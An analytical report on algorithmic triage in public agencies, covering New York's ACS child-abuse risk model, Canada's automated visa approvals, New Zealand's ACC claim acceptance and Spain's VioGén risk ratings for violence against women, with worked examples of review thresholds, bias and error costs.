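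ACS could choose by lot which cases to review among those close to the threshold, where the ranking barely distinguishes between families and the unit can't review them all anyway. It could find out much sooner how often a review leads to a new interview, a service or a court case. Without any such evidence, ACS can defend how it chooses cases for review but can't show that the reviews protect children.

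#### Secrecy

ACS doesn't tell families, their attorneys or its own caseworkers when the model flags a case. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents in family court, told The Markup that the evidence her office receives from the agency contains no sign of these tools. Washington interviewed 13 Black parents who had been through the system, and only two knew that ACS used algorithms. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, objects that families can't easily challenge closer scrutiny without knowing what led to it.

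Keeping scores from investigators makes sense while a case is open, because a high score could bias how they see everything in the home. That reason no longer applies once the case closes, so it doesn't explain why ACS never tells the family the score. According to Defector, ACS says the algorithms need no public oversight because they only prioritize cases for employees to review. Although the model only orders a queue and staff make every decision about a family, parents have good reason to care where they are in the queue, because that can determine whether investigators call their children's teachers.

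City-wide oversight remains limited. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the city had only partially implemented the state comptroller's 2023 recommendations and still had no formal process for public concerns about AI systems. A new law required the city to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, with a complaints process, by June. By August the city had budgeted for six positions but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

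#### Race and poverty

Critics object most strongly to the model's variables. Joyce McMillan, who runs the campaign group Just Making A Change for Families, asked whether her neighborhood alone made her more likely to be abusive or neglectful. The model does not use race directly, but geography and other variables may act as partial proxies for it, according to the audit. Many of the remaining variables are correlated with poverty.

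The model's training data is also uneven. The Markup reports that people in New York City report Black families to ACS at seven times the rate of white families, and that Black families are 13 times as likely to have a child removed. Jenna Lauter of the New York Civil Liberties Union argues that heavier surveillance of some communities skews the data. A malicious caller could also raise a family's score, because calls count towards it. Jasmine Mitchell, a mother in Brooklyn, was investigated twice, and ACS deemed both cases unfounded. She blames one on an ex-boyfriend and the other on a disgruntled business partner.

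Richard Wexler, who heads the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, calls such algorithms self-fulfilling prophecies. If an agency mistakes a family's poverty for neglect and the family is still poor a year later, the agency will probably make the same mistake again, and the prediction will look correct. This argument is strongest for models that predict any new finding against a family. The ACS model predicts physical and sexual abuse, which is harder to confuse with poverty. Still, investigators can substantiate abuse only in families that someone reports, and they see some families far more often than others.

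Kaufman conceded that "no predictive tool is entirely free from bias". She said that ACS mixes current and past data to avoid relying on historical patterns, and audits the model to check for similar performance across all racial and ethnic groups. ACS argues that risk models can improve outcomes for children by directing resources better. Washington criticizes the whole system but notes emerging research suggesting that such algorithms have not increased disparities for Black children.

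Results elsewhere are mixed. Los Angeles County found no increase in racial bias during a pilot and adopted its tool permanently. California dropped a state-level project after a report concluded that it would not make children safer and could increase racial bias.

Even good results on these measures would not answer much of the critics' case. A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still send one of them to review far more often, as DWP's advances model does with non-UK nationals. It can also make disparities no worse and still leave them very large. It would be more useful to compare the shares of Black and white families that the model selects with the shares that the old criteria would have selected. If the model selects fewer Black families and finds as much abuse, it is an improvement, even if its data are biased. ACS can make that comparison because it has already run both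 methods on past cases.

### Severity or uncertainty

ACS sends its reviewers the cases with the highest predicted risk of a severe outcome. Another approach is **selective prediction**, in which the model handles cases where its confidence is above a set level and passes the rest to a person. Raising that level gives people more work but should leave fewer mistakes among the cases the model keeps.

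Selective prediction works well only when all mistakes are about equally serious, as when a system sorts letters by topic. Suppose a model is 60% sure that it should approve a $100 payment and 98% sure that it should refuse a claim for someone's only income, where a wrong refusal would cost the claimant $20,000. Selective prediction sends the payment to a person because the model is less sure about it. But the expected loss is $40 on the payment (40% of $100) and $400 on the refusal (2% of $20,000). If a review costs $50 and prevents four-fifths of the expected loss, only the refusal is worth reviewing.

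Confidence thresholds also cause problems when the harm is rare. If a model gives a family a 2% risk of severe harm, its confidence that no such harm will occur is 98%. The 600 riskiest families in the invented table have an average risk of 2%, so a rule that referred every case below 90% confidence might refer none of them.

**Learning to defer** also takes the reviewer's ability into account. Developers train the system on human decisions as well as correct answers, so that it passes on the cases where a person is likely to do better than the model. Suppose a model reads 70% of handwritten letters correctly and staff read 65%, while for the accounts of self-employed people the model gets 85% right and staff get 97%. Selective prediction would send staff the letters because the model is less sure of them, whereas learning to defer would send the accounts because staff are more accurate than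 the model on those. But an agency needs many cases with both a staff decision and a known correct answer, and it has to collect them again when the staff or the rules change.

Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of discussions among caseworkers who could see the scores. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded uncertain ones in the middle of the range. Even when scores were extreme, they seldom changed their decisions to match, because they thought the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context. An agency that refers uncertain cases to a person should therefore expect the score to contribute little and give reviewers enough time to work from the facts.

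A confident low score can also reduce human attention. Since May 2023 ACS has used another model to find families who probably won't need the agency again within 24 months. It scores each investigation on days 10 and 40, and managers can then consider closing a low-risk case before the usual 60 days. The caseworker makes the final decision without knowing that a model produced the recommendation. Such a model can be right almost every time and still miss serious cases. In the invented example, 30 of the 56,400 unflagged cases have severe outcomes, which is only one in 1,880 but accounts for half of all severe outcomes.

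Most public agencies would do better to choose cases for review by expected harm, which depends partly on the model's uncertainty. An agency can use uncertainty alone for routine work such as reading pay stubs, if a misread figure has modest consequences and staff can easily correct it.

### How configuration changes the queue

Both approaches depend on the score, which can change for reasons unrelated to the cases. An April 2026 experiment in *Beyond accuracy* measured the size of such changes. The researcher used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. She compared eight configurations of the model, varying features such as whether the instructions included examples or asked for reasoning before the answer.

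The configurations were about equally accurate when measured against human coders' labels, at between 68.2% and 70.3%. But when the same rule was applied to all of them, referring any answer with a score below 0.99 to a person, the share of answers referred ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. An agency with 60,000 cases a year would have 540 to review at the lowest rate and 24,600 at the highest.

The rule was moderately useful in the default configuration. It referred 36.0% of the answers, and the rest were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for all answers. This implies that the referred answers included about two-thirds of the mistakes. When the model was told to reason step by step, the rule referred 0.9% of the answers, or about 11, so perfect reviewers could have corrected at most that many of the roughly 378 mistakes.

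The score was the highest probability the model gave to any valid topic code at one point in its output. With step-by-step reasoning, that point may come before the final answer, so the score may have little to do with the answer. The experiment therefore does not show that reasoning makes language models overconfident. The reviews were also hypothetical, so nobody knows how many mistakes people would have corrected. But an agency could easily make the same technical error, and its records would still show that uncertain cases went to a person.

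Instead of using a model's confidence score, an agency can send a person the cases on which several versions of the model disagree, but this misses errors that all the versions share. All eight configurations gave the same answer to 908 questions, and 191 of those answers differed from the human label. An agency that reviewed only the 291 disputed questions would have missed more than half of the default configuration's mistakes.

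An agency should recheck its threshold whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the way it calculates the score. It can run the old and new versions on the same past cases and compare how many each one refers, which ones, and how many known mistakes are among them. ACS avoids sudden changes in workload by reviewing a roughly fixed number of cases from the top of the list. But retraining can change which families are at the top, and a steady total of 3,000 reviews a year would not reveal that change. The city's disclosure gives no figure for how many families both the old and retrained models would select.

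## Automating approvals and leaving refusals to people

An agency can also choose cases for review by whether the decision would be an approval or a refusal. Under **approval-only automation**, the system may approve a request but never refuse one. A person decides every request the system doesn't approve, including many that deserve approval. DWP's advances model works roughly this way, because it releases low-scoring payments and leaves refusals to staff.

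The reasoning for automating only approvals is that a wrong refusal harms the applicant, while a wrong approval mostly harms the agency. Some agencies conclude that such a system cannot harm applicants at all. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) argues this about two work-permit tools in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023). It answered "yes" to the question of whether the stakes of the decisions were very high, but expected "little to no impact" on people's rights because the tools only sort applications and approve some of them.

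### Canada's visitor visas

In 2018 IRCC began piloting the approach on online visitor-visa applications, starting with those from China in April and adding those from India in August. Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada’s Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, reports that the two countries accounted for just over half of all visitor-visa applications that year. IRCC chose visitor visas partly because being refused one usually matters less than being refused permanent residence, although Nalbandian notes that a refusal matters a great deal to someone with a dying relative in Canada.

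Applicants must be both eligible and admissible. They are eligible if they meet the requirements of the visa, including that they will leave on time. Admissibility covers matters such as security, criminal record and health. The system can approve only eligibility.

Rules written by visa officers first pick out the files that need a person from the start, such as those with signs of criminality or those of children travelling alone, who need a consent letter. A decision tree, a sequence of either-or questions that software derived from past decisions, then sorts the remaining files into three tiers. Laferrière and McPherson (2019), in *Augmented Decision-making @ IRCC*, give the share of files in each tier for the China pilot. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

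| Route | Share of online applications | Who assesses eligibility |
|---|---:|---|
| Straight to an officer | 38% | Officer |
| Tier 1, low complexity | 40% | System |
| Tier 2, medium complexity | 11% | Officer |
| Tier 3, high complexity | 12% | Officer |

An officer then checks the admissibility of every applicant and makes the final decision. According to Nalbandian, IRCC told officers not to reopen eligibility on tier 1 files unless they came across relevant information during the admissibility check or when verifying the passport. So the officer who signs a tier 1 visa has normally judged only admissibility. The decision-maker of record for eligibility is a director general, who approved the officers' rules before IRCC put them into the system.

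The time needed for a tier 1 file fell by 87%, from 6 minutes 48 seconds to 52 seconds. With 40 such files in every 100, this saves nearly four hours of officers' time per 100 applications. In January 2022 IRCC updated the Chinese and Indian models and added a third for all other countries, according to its *Question Period Note* (2026). IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reports that this type of automation has assessed more than 7 million applications across the department's programmes. For some electronic travel authorisations, and under a temporary measure for Ukrainians, IRCC approves the whole application automatically, according to its *Uses of technology across the department*.

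#### How IRCC checks the approvals

Every day during the pilot, IRCC gave 10% of the tier 1 files to officers who did not know that the model had found the applicants eligible. It then compared their decisions with the model's, which is a good use of blind review. Nalbandian reports that the decisions matched in 99% of cases from the launch until February 2020. IRCC was still sending some automatically approved files for full human review in 2022.

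However, the check can find only cases where the model approved someone whom an officer would have refused. If an officer wrongly refuses someone in tier 3, that file is never in the sample. IRCC also tracks whether the visitors it admits later break the rules, but this too reveals only wrong approvals.

The 99% figure also measures agreement with officers, and the model learned from officers' past decisions. The model and the officers could misjudge a group of applicants in the same way, and their agreement would still be almost perfect.

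#### What officers see

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to IRCC's impact assessment of the visa system, officers do not know the triage rules and receive no information about the system's analysis. The withheld information is probably the system's reasons and not its result, since officers need to know which files are in tier 1 to follow the instruction to leave tier 1 eligibility alone.

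IRCC is more open with staff about the work-permit tools. Officers get a spreadsheet with the triage result for each application and key facts from the file. IRCC trains them not to let the result influence them, and the manual describes the triage groups as administrative, with no bearing on an applicant's risk. If so, it is hard to see why the officer assessing the application needs the label. IRCC could remove the label after using it to assign the file.

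### Accident claims in New Zealand

The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) is New Zealand's state insurer for injuries caused by accidents. A doctor, physiotherapist or other provider lodges the claim, and ACC decides whether the law covers the injury. Its staff used to process more than two million claims a year by hand and accepted over 96% of them. Since September 2018, an automated system has accepted straightforward claims.

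ACC (2018) describes a statistical model, trained on past claims, that estimates the probability that ACC would accept a claim. The diagnosis counts for more than all the other factors combined. The other factors include the delay before the claim was lodged, the provider's history, certain words in the description of the accident and the claimant's age, which counts least. ACC left gender and ethnicity out of the model.

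The system can accept a claim or pass it to staff, but it cannot decline one. It accepts any claim above the threshold. A claim just below the threshold goes to a second model, which scores its complexity and accepts it if it is simple, on the grounds that such claims cost little and would not benefit from a closer look. Claims well below the threshold go to staff however simple they are. If a claim lists several diagnoses, one low score holds up the whole claim, so a patient with a sprained ankle and alcohol poisoning has to wait for a person to assess both.

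ACC reviewed the system's first year in October 2019 and released the review in *Your Official Information Act request* (2022). The system had accepted 1.18 million claims. ACC first set it to accept 70% of the claims within its scope, but this sent so many to the assessment teams that their performance suffered. ACC lowered the thresholds after four weeks and again in early 2019, until the system accepted 90%. At 45,000 new claims a week, this cut the weekly number held for staff from about 12,800 to about 4,300. ACC later gave the share accepted as 92% in *How we use algorithms to improve customer experience*.

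ACC had evidence that it was safe to lower the threshold when staff were overloaded. Staff check about 650 automatically accepted claims every week, and by the time of the review they had checked 37,000 and found seven that ACC should have declined. At that rate, about 220 of the 1.18 million acceptances were wrong. ACC's consultants advised rebuilding the models if the checks found more than 30 errors in 20,000 claims, and the worst result so far was five. The checkers apparently know that the system has accepted these claims, so automation bias may make the error rate look lower than it is. In most of the mistakes, the accident described could not have caused the injury, which the system cannot detect.

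#### Sensitive claims

About 5% of new claims are specialist claims, which the system does not decide. They include hearing loss, injuries caused by medical treatment, and "sensitive" claims, ACC's term for those that arise from sexual violence. ACC gets sensitive claims to the right people in three ways. Many arrive on a separate form that bypasses the automated process. For those on the standard form, rules check for particular injury codes and words in the accident description, and route matching claims to a specialist team. The acceptance model also holds every claim lodged a year or more after the event. ACC notes that this catches claims that are typically lodged late, such as sensitive ones.

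The review found that most claims the rules sent to the sensitive claims team belonged there, but it could not show how many sensitive claims the rules missed. ACC measured the share of all sensitive claims that the rules picked out at registration, and this share looked low because claims on the separate form counted as missed.

Failing to identify a claim's type matters even if the system accepts the claim. ACC acknowledges that clients may wait longer for the right support if staff identify their claim type only after registration. If a doctor records a recent assault as a wrist fracture from a fall, the system could accept the claim within minutes and still leave the patient without specialist help.

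### Waiting in the other queue

IRCC argues that automatic approvals free officers to work on other cases, so that all applicants benefit. This is true if the department keeps the officers and lets them spend the saved time on those cases. In the China pilot, the four hours saved per 100 applications would have allowed nearly four extra minutes for each of the roughly 60 files that still needed an eligibility decision.

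Officers probably don't have those minutes now. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed says internal IRCC figures suggest officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. In the pilot, tier 1 files took 52 seconds and every other reported processing time was over six minutes, which would put the average for all files at about four minutes. Either officers have become much faster since then or the two sets of figures measure different things.

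ACC's figures are easier to interpret and suggest the benefits went mainly to the simplest claims. The share of claims approved within an hour rose from under 20% to 65%, yet the average time for a simple approval fell only from 14 hours to about 12.5. If both figures cover the same claims, the slower 35% now take around 35 hours on average. Those claims may have become slower, because otherwise the claims that moved into the first hour would previously have taken only about four hours on average, which seems short for a manual process.

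Visa applicants wait much longer. Das and colleagues analysed posts on Reddit, where applicants compared their waits with an official estimate that had risen from about 210 days to over 390. One woman wanted her parents with her for the birth of her child in November, after IRCC had refused their earlier applications. Such posts come from people with a reason to complain and cannot show that the triage caused any delay. But they make it hard to accept that sorting applications has almost no effect on anyone, because someone in the slower queue can lose a job offer or miss a wedding.

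### When a missing approval looks like a warning

A person who handles only the cases a system did not approve will see a higher proportion of refusals than before, even if no applicant's chances have changed. For example, when ACC staff processed every claim, they declined about 4 in 100. The system now accepts about 85 of every 100 claims. If ACC still declines 4, all of them are among the 15 or so that reach staff, so the proportion of an assessor's claims that are declined has risen from 4% to about 28%.

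An assessor can reasonably be more careful with these claims, but may start to look for grounds to decline them, even though nearly three-quarters should still succeed. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* raises the same concern about visa officers who know an application's tier, and Ziaie Moayyed thinks officers who know a file is high-risk search for reasons to refuse it.

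IRCC replies that it trains officers not to read the lack of an automatic approval as a recommendation to refuse. For visitor records, which let people extend a stay in Canada, IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* adds that officers approve most of the applications that the tool doesn't. Training helps, but mixing easy files in with the others is a better safeguard, because an officer can't treat a file as suspect if it might be an easy one. IRCC's blind sample does only a little of this mixing. In the pilot, it would have supplied about 4 of every 65 files that officers assessed for eligibility, so an officer who assumed that the model had not approved a given file would have been right 94% of the time.

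It is unclear whether the sorting has raised refusals, because nobody can separate its effect from that of other changes made before the refusal rate rose. In a briefing for its minister, IRCC (2025) reported a 16% higher global visa refusal rate in 2024, after it had changed its risk triage, its guidance to officers and its screening of high-risk countries. But the episode shows that a department can tighten its policy by changing how it sorts files, even if no tool refuses one.

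IRCC also uses its Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, launched in 2023, to find patterns in confirmed cases of misuse, such as forged documents. The department uses these patterns to select applications for further verification. Officers who decide individual applications do not receive the tool's output directly, and a two-step human process is meant to stop them from refusing people merely because of a flag. IRCC can therefore truthfully say that none of its systems recommends a refusal, but some applicants undergo extra checks because of patterns in other people's files.

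### Who gets the quick approval

ACC found no significant difference in automatic acceptance between men and women. The rate was around 90% for every ethnic group. It was slightly higher for Asian claimants, at 92%, apparently because they lodged fewer claims for conditions that ACC usually declines, such as hernias and sunburn. Age makes a small difference. The model gives its lowest scores to 20-year-olds, because many of the claims that ACC declined in that age group involved self-harm, alcohol or poisoning.

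These figures show whose claims skip human review, but not how staff treat the people whose claims are held. An agency would also need to compare decline rates and waiting times among those held claims.

Visa applicants have more reason to worry about unequal treatment. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives people whom the department has approved to visit in the past ten years as an example of candidates for streamlined processing. A past approval is a sensible sign of low risk, but using it also carries earlier decisions into new ones. If officers once refused too many people from a country, fewer of its citizens now have the record needed for a quick approval.

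According to New Canadian Media, a parliamentary committee found in 2022 that racial bias had contributed to low approval rates for French-speaking Africans in a related programme, study permits. Their approval rate had fallen as low as 27%. By 2023 it was 34%, against 38% for English-speaking Africans. These figures do not concern the visitor-visa models, and no comparable independent review has examined whether the triage produces similar gaps. IRCC says that its officers assess every application fairly, whatever the country of origin, and that its tools are "primarily rules-based".

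Yameena Ansari, another immigration lawyer, says applicants have no formal way to challenge a triage classification and that the records they can request contain no simple note of whether automation played a role. IRCC keeps its rules secret to prevent fraud. ACC shows claimants their scores, as its *Explaining your claim information* sets out, and has published the main factors behind them. ACC can probably do this safely because a health professional lodges the claim and a wrong acceptance usually costs little.

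### The price of a wrong approval

The formula for when a review is worth its cost also applies to approvals. Suppose a manual check costs $20 and catches every wrong approval. ACC's checks found one in about 5,300 acceptances, so checking them all would pay only if a wrong acceptance cost more than about $105,000. IRCC's officers disagreed with up to 1 in 100 of the model's approvals. At that rate, if every disagreement was a real mistake by the model, checking would pay once a mistake cost more than $2,000. Automating only approvals is therefore much easier to justify for sprained ankle claims than for visa applications, unless the officer's admissibility check catches many of the model's mistakes.

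A mistaken approval can also harm the person approved. ACC says it can revisit an acceptance if new information appears later. By then the claimant may have begun treatment or taken time off work, expecting ACC to pay, and would have been better off with a slower but correct refusal.

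## Special-needs categories: Spain's system for violence against women

ACC sends claims arising from sexual violence to a specialist team because its standard process doesn't suit them. Spain's police have a similar problem when they protect women from violent partners, but their standard process is a risk rating, and a wrong rating can lead to a woman's death. The Interior Ministry launched the rating system, VioGén, in July 2007. VioGén estimates the risk that a man will again be violent towards his current or former female partner, and police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, the ministry's policing branch, set out the rules for the current version, VioGén-2, in *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which it issued in January and which took effect on 30 June. By then officers had made more than 7.1 million assessments.

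### From a police report to a risk level

When a woman reports violence, an officer fills in a questionnaire about her, the man she reports and their history. The 2019 version had 35 indicators. The officer answers yes, no or "don't know" to each one, and should check the woman's account against witnesses, relatives, documents and the man. The police must complete an assessment before she leaves the station, but they have 72 hours to improve it.

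The software weights each indicator, adds up the weights and compares the total with fixed cut-offs. *Auditoría Externa de VioGén*, an external audit by the Spanish foundation Eticas, reports that in an earlier version a total above 21.886 meant medium risk and one above 34.715 meant high risk. The developers wanted few women in danger to fall below the lowest cut-off and most serious cases to reach at least medium. They also wanted the number of women at each level to match the resources available to protect them, so the levels partly reflect how many officers Spain has.

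VioGén had five risk levels until 2025 and now has four. The table gives the rules for each level and the number of active cases on 31 October 2025, from the Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025). Women at each level also get the protection listed for all lower levels.

| Level | Active cases | Reassessment due within | Main police measures |
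|---|---:|---|---|
| Low | 89,006 | 60 days with court measures in force, otherwise 90 | Emergency numbers, advice, calls or visits |
| Medium | 14,753 | 30 days | Interview in person, occasional patrols near home and work |
| High | 988 | 7 days | Frequent random checks on the man's movements |
| Extreme | 23 | 72 hours | Permanent protection in person |

At these intervals, October's caseload would require between 1,600 and 2,100 reassessments a day, 60% to 70% of them for low-risk cases. Officers use a second questionnaire for routine reassessments, but return to the first if the man attacks again or breaks a court order.

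### An override that only goes up

Officers may raise the risk level that the software assigns if they see signs of danger that the indicators don't cover. They may not lower it, because mistakenly leaving a woman unprotected is worse than wasting police time on an unnecessary patrol. The restriction also prevents an officer who doesn't believe her from reducing her protection. The increase may be temporary, because the next reassessment can produce a lower level.

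The main drawback is that protection can be spread too thinly. If officers raised another 5% of October's low-risk cases to medium, about 4,450 more women would need medium-level protection. That would increase the number at medium or above by 28%, and without more staff, the women already at those levels would get less attention. Officers who lack the resources for the required measures must tell their superiors and record the problem.

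Officers seem to rarely override the automatic level. Eticas reports that they kept it in 95% of cases, a figure from a 2014 publication by Zurita Bayona. *IA que sugiere soluciones* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) treats the figure as current and argues that the recommendation has become in effect the decision, because officers interpret everything else in light of the level they see first.

This may be true, but the 95% is weak evidence for it. The figure is more than a decade old, and it includes cases where officers thought the level was too high but had to accept it. An agency with a one-way override should let staff record that they would have chosen a lower level, even if this has no effect on the case. Otherwise it can't tell whether staff accepted a level because they agreed with it or because they couldn't lower it.

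### Five groups with extra steps

Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues, researchers at two universities in Valencia, note that a woman's risk level estimates the risk of any new act of violence, including psychological abuse and breaches of court orders. Women at the same level may therefore need very different protection. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad defines five groups of "high-complexity" cases that require extra work by the police.

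**Cases of special relevance** are those in which a particular combination of answers greatly increases the probability of very serious or lethal violence. Since 2019, VioGén has had a separate scale for this, the H scale, with 13 indicators. Some of the strongest predictors are not obvious signs of violence. According to Eticas, suicide threats multiplied the odds of a killing by about 8, recent money or work problems by 6, and the woman's own addiction or substance abuse by 5.

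In each of these cases, the system alerts the judge and the prosecutor, recommending further assessment and other urgent measures. Officers must explain the danger to the woman and ask the prosecutor to seek electronic monitoring of the man. At medium or high risk, they must also wait at least seven days before the first reassessment. The wait prevents a sudden drop in protection and gives forensic experts time to examine the case if the judge requests it.

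**Children at risk** is a similar flag for cases in which the answers suggest that the man's violence could extend to children in the woman's care. It recommends a forensic assessment of the children and the rest of the family. Police also ask schools, doctors and social services for any signs of abuse.

**Persistent aggressors** are men who continue to be violent after other women have reported them or courts have convicted them. The system finds the earlier records and drafts an alert, and officers add what makes this man dangerous. They warn him that he is under police supervision. If the case is also one of special relevance, they reassess the risk to the other women with active cases against him and contact those whose cases closed less than 90 days earlier.

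Officers may also tell a woman that the man already has a record in VioGén, but not what he did. To be told, she must be at high or extreme risk, or at medium risk with the special-relevance flag, and the reported violence must be serious. The earlier reports must normally be less than five years old, and officers must judge that telling her is necessary and proportionate.

In **resistant cases**, a woman obstructs or refuses police protection. The rules list fear, emotional attachment and economic dependence among the causes, and disability, addiction and migration as factors that can make the resistance worse. Officers must tell the judge and the prosecutor and refer her to victim support. But the police close the case if she repeatedly refuses protection, her risk is low or medium, and no court measures are in force. Closing it respects her decision but can also end protection for a woman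 who refuses because she is afraid of the man, so the police must look into her reasons first.

**Cases with aggravating factors** involve repeat offending, very serious violence or attempted murder. This definition is the loosest of the five because it also mentions strangulation, knives and serious mental illness in the man, but sets no score or minimum number of factors. Officers must intensify protection and follow the case closely, and they largely decide for themselves what that involves.

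### Deaths among women at the lowest levels

Sanz Gallardo cites the killing of Lobna Hemid in 2022, after VioGén had rated her at low risk, as an example of a score that led to too little protection. Low ratings are common among women killed after making a report. From 2007 to 2016, partners or former partners killed 602 women in Spain, 94 of whom had made an earlier report. Martínez Garay and colleagues list risk levels for 81 of those 94: 40 at "no appreciable risk", 24 at low, 13 at medium and four at high. Thus 79% of the women with a known level were in the two lowest categories.

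Most deaths occurred at the two lowest risk levels because far more women were there (94% of active cases in 2015), so the deaths do not show that the ratings were worthless. Between 2013 and 2015, about 0.01% of cases at the lowest level ended in a killing, compared with 0.32% at the high level. A woman rated high-risk was roughly 32 times as likely to be killed as one at the lowest level, even though she was supposed to get much more protection.

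The H scale is meant to find some of these women. The ministry records special relevance only at medium risk or above, so a woman with this flag gets at least medium-level protection, even if her other answers suggest little risk of another assault.

### 846 cases for one killing

Martínez Garay and colleagues calculated how many cases are flagged for each killing the H scale could flag in advance. Between 2014 and 2023, partners or former partners killed about 53 women a year, of whom only about 16 had made an earlier report. A 2021 study by López-Ossorio and colleagues put the scale's sensitivity at about 80%, so at best it would flag 13 of those 16. Between January and September 2024, there were an average of 10,956 cases of special relevance a month. Dividing about 11,000 flagged cases by 13 gives 846 for each of those 13 killings.

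A flagged case is still about seven times as likely as an average one to end in a killing. There are 16 killings a year among about 100,000 active cases in total, or one in 6,250.

The ratio is probably too low, because it compares deaths over a year with what appears to be the number of flagged cases at one time. If a flag lasted six months on average, about 22,000 cases would carry it during a year, and the ratio would be about 1,700 to 1. But the ratio counts only killings, and the flag also covers very serious violence that the woman survives. If many of the other 845 cases involve such violence, the ratio considerably understates how useful the flag is.

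The researchers also calculate that the ratio would fall to 262 to 1 if every woman who was later killed had first made a report. This assumes that the number of flagged cases would stay at 11,000, but many other women would presumably make reports too, and some of their cases would be flagged. If flagged cases increased in line with deaths after a report, the ratio would stay at around 850 to 1.

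#### Why protection and detention need different evidence

A ratio of 846 to 1 can justify more protection. If, for illustration, extra protection cost €1,000 per flagged case and prevented a fifth of the killings that would otherwise occur, preventing one killing would cost about €4.2 million (846 × €1,000 ÷ 0.2). The same money would also prevent some of the much more common non-lethal assaults. The extra checks would intrude on 845 other men without detaining them.

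Pre-trial detention based on the same flag would mean jailing 846 men to prevent at most one killing. At six months each, their imprisonment would total 423 years. Martínez Garay and colleagues reject this as disproportionate. Using a higher risk level instead of the flag would not solve the problem, because even among cases rated high risk, only about one in 310 ended in a killing between 2013 and 2015.

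A judge can still detain a man on the evidence in his own case, such as a recent attempt to strangle the woman or repeated breaches of a court order. The flag is a good reason to look for that evidence quickly, so the alert recommends a further assessment. But judges may get so many alerts that they learn little from each one. If there were still about 11,000 flagged cases in October 2025, they made up about 70% of all cases at medium risk or above.

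#### When success looks like a false alarm

These ratios also count a flag as wrong whenever no killing follows, even if a patrol or an electronic tag prevented one. To the police, such a case looks the same as one in which the man was never going to kill anyone.

Suppose that 20 flagged women and three unflagged women would be killed in a year without protection, and that protection saves seven of the flagged women. Then 13 flagged women and three unflagged women are killed, so the measured sensitivity is 81% (13 of 16). But the scale flagged 20 of the 23 women who would have been killed without protection, or 87%. If protection had saved all 20, the measured sensitivity would be zero, because only the three unflagged women would have been killed.

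An agency that ignored this could remove a useful indicator because it appeared to predict nothing. An experiment would resolve this, but González-Prieto and colleagues, cited by Eticas, consider a control group impossible for legal, ethical and social reasons. The ministry could instead compare women just above and just below a cut-off, who face similar danger but get different protection. Killings are too rare for this comparison, but repeat assaults are probably common enough.

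### Women born outside Spain

Martínez Garay and colleagues found that women born abroad are overrepresented in VioGén, especially among closed cases and at the lowest risk levels. The ministry attributes this to these women reporting fewer new assaults after their first report, which leads the system to estimate a lower risk for them. The researchers suspect that the women may suffer just as many assaults but go back to the police less often, in which case VioGén would be underestimating their risk.

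They checked this against killings, which come to light even if a woman never returns to the police. From 2015 to 2021, partners or former partners killed 84 women who had made an earlier report, 43 born in Spain and 41 born abroad. The rate over the seven years was 2.48 deaths per million women born in Spain and 12.88 per million women born abroad, about five times as high.

This makes it hard to believe that women born abroad are safer after a report, but it doesn't prove that VioGén underestimates their risk. Surveys show that they suffer more violence and report it more often, so more of them would die after a report even if VioGén rated everyone equally well. A fairer test would compare deaths per registered case at each risk level. The ministry could probably do this, since its monthly statistics have a field for the woman's country of birth.

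Some migrants might not go back to the police, for good reasons. If a woman is in Spain illegally, officers must tell the immigration authorities, although any penalty proceedings have to wait until the criminal case ends. Officers may also refuse to take her report, and then neither a risk score nor a special-needs category can help her. One migrant told Eticas that officers rejected her first complaint and told her to go back to her country. She travelled to another city, where the police accepted the complaint and VioGén rated her at high risk.

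### What women told the auditors

The ministry refused to give Eticas the data behind VioGén, so the auditors worked with the Ana Bella Foundation, a survivors' organisation, to interview 31 women who had been through the system. More than 80% described problems with the questionnaire. Many had answered it in shock just after an assault, and one had an anxiety attack and went to hospital. About 35% had never learned their risk level, and one thought the score was the distance in metres that a restraining order required the man to keep from her.

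The sample is small and comes from a single network, so the percentages may not apply to women in general. But the accounts show a weakness in categories based on a questionnaire. A woman who is too upset to mention the man's suicide threats could miss the special-relevance flag because of one wrong answer. The 72 hours officers have to revise the assessment therefore matter, provided that someone speaks to her again in that time.

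Eticas also found that most studies of VioGén came from people who had helped develop it. Those studies may well be sound, but outsiders can't check them without the data.

### What VioGén-2 changed

The most visible change in VioGén-2 is the removal of the "no appreciable risk" level. The name was misleading, since some women at that level later suffered serious assaults. But most women at that level seem to have moved only to low risk. The two lowest levels together held 87% of active cases in 2021, and low risk alone held 85% in October 2025. Women at low risk without court measures still wait up to 90 days for a reassessment, as women at the abolished level did.

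The new name may still help if it makes women and officers more careful. Sanz Gallardo also lists mandatory information about the woman's circumstances, personalised protection plans and better coordination between institutions, and believes these changes give officers more room for judgement, although officers can still override the system in only one direction. Some of the changes are also not entirely new, since personalised plans date from 2019 and the rules on persistent aggressors and resistant cases come from instructions issued between 2021 and 2023.

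### Designing a category

An agency that creates a special-needs category has to decide how precisely to define it. A fixed test, like the one for special relevance, treats the same answers the same way in every police station, and researchers can compare its results with what happens later. Australia's priority rule for people with motor neurone disease in aged care is simpler still, because it is based on a diagnosis.

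But fixed lists can exclude people for poor reasons. Officers can tell a woman about a persistent aggressor's record only if they find that he has threatened or planned to harm her, is extremely jealous and has a history of violence or addiction, and that she has said she intends to leave him. A woman whose case meets every other condition but who hasn't mentioned leaving doesn't qualify, although she may be planning to leave and afraid to say so. Open criteria like those for aggravating factors avoid this problem, but two officers may apply them differently to the same case.

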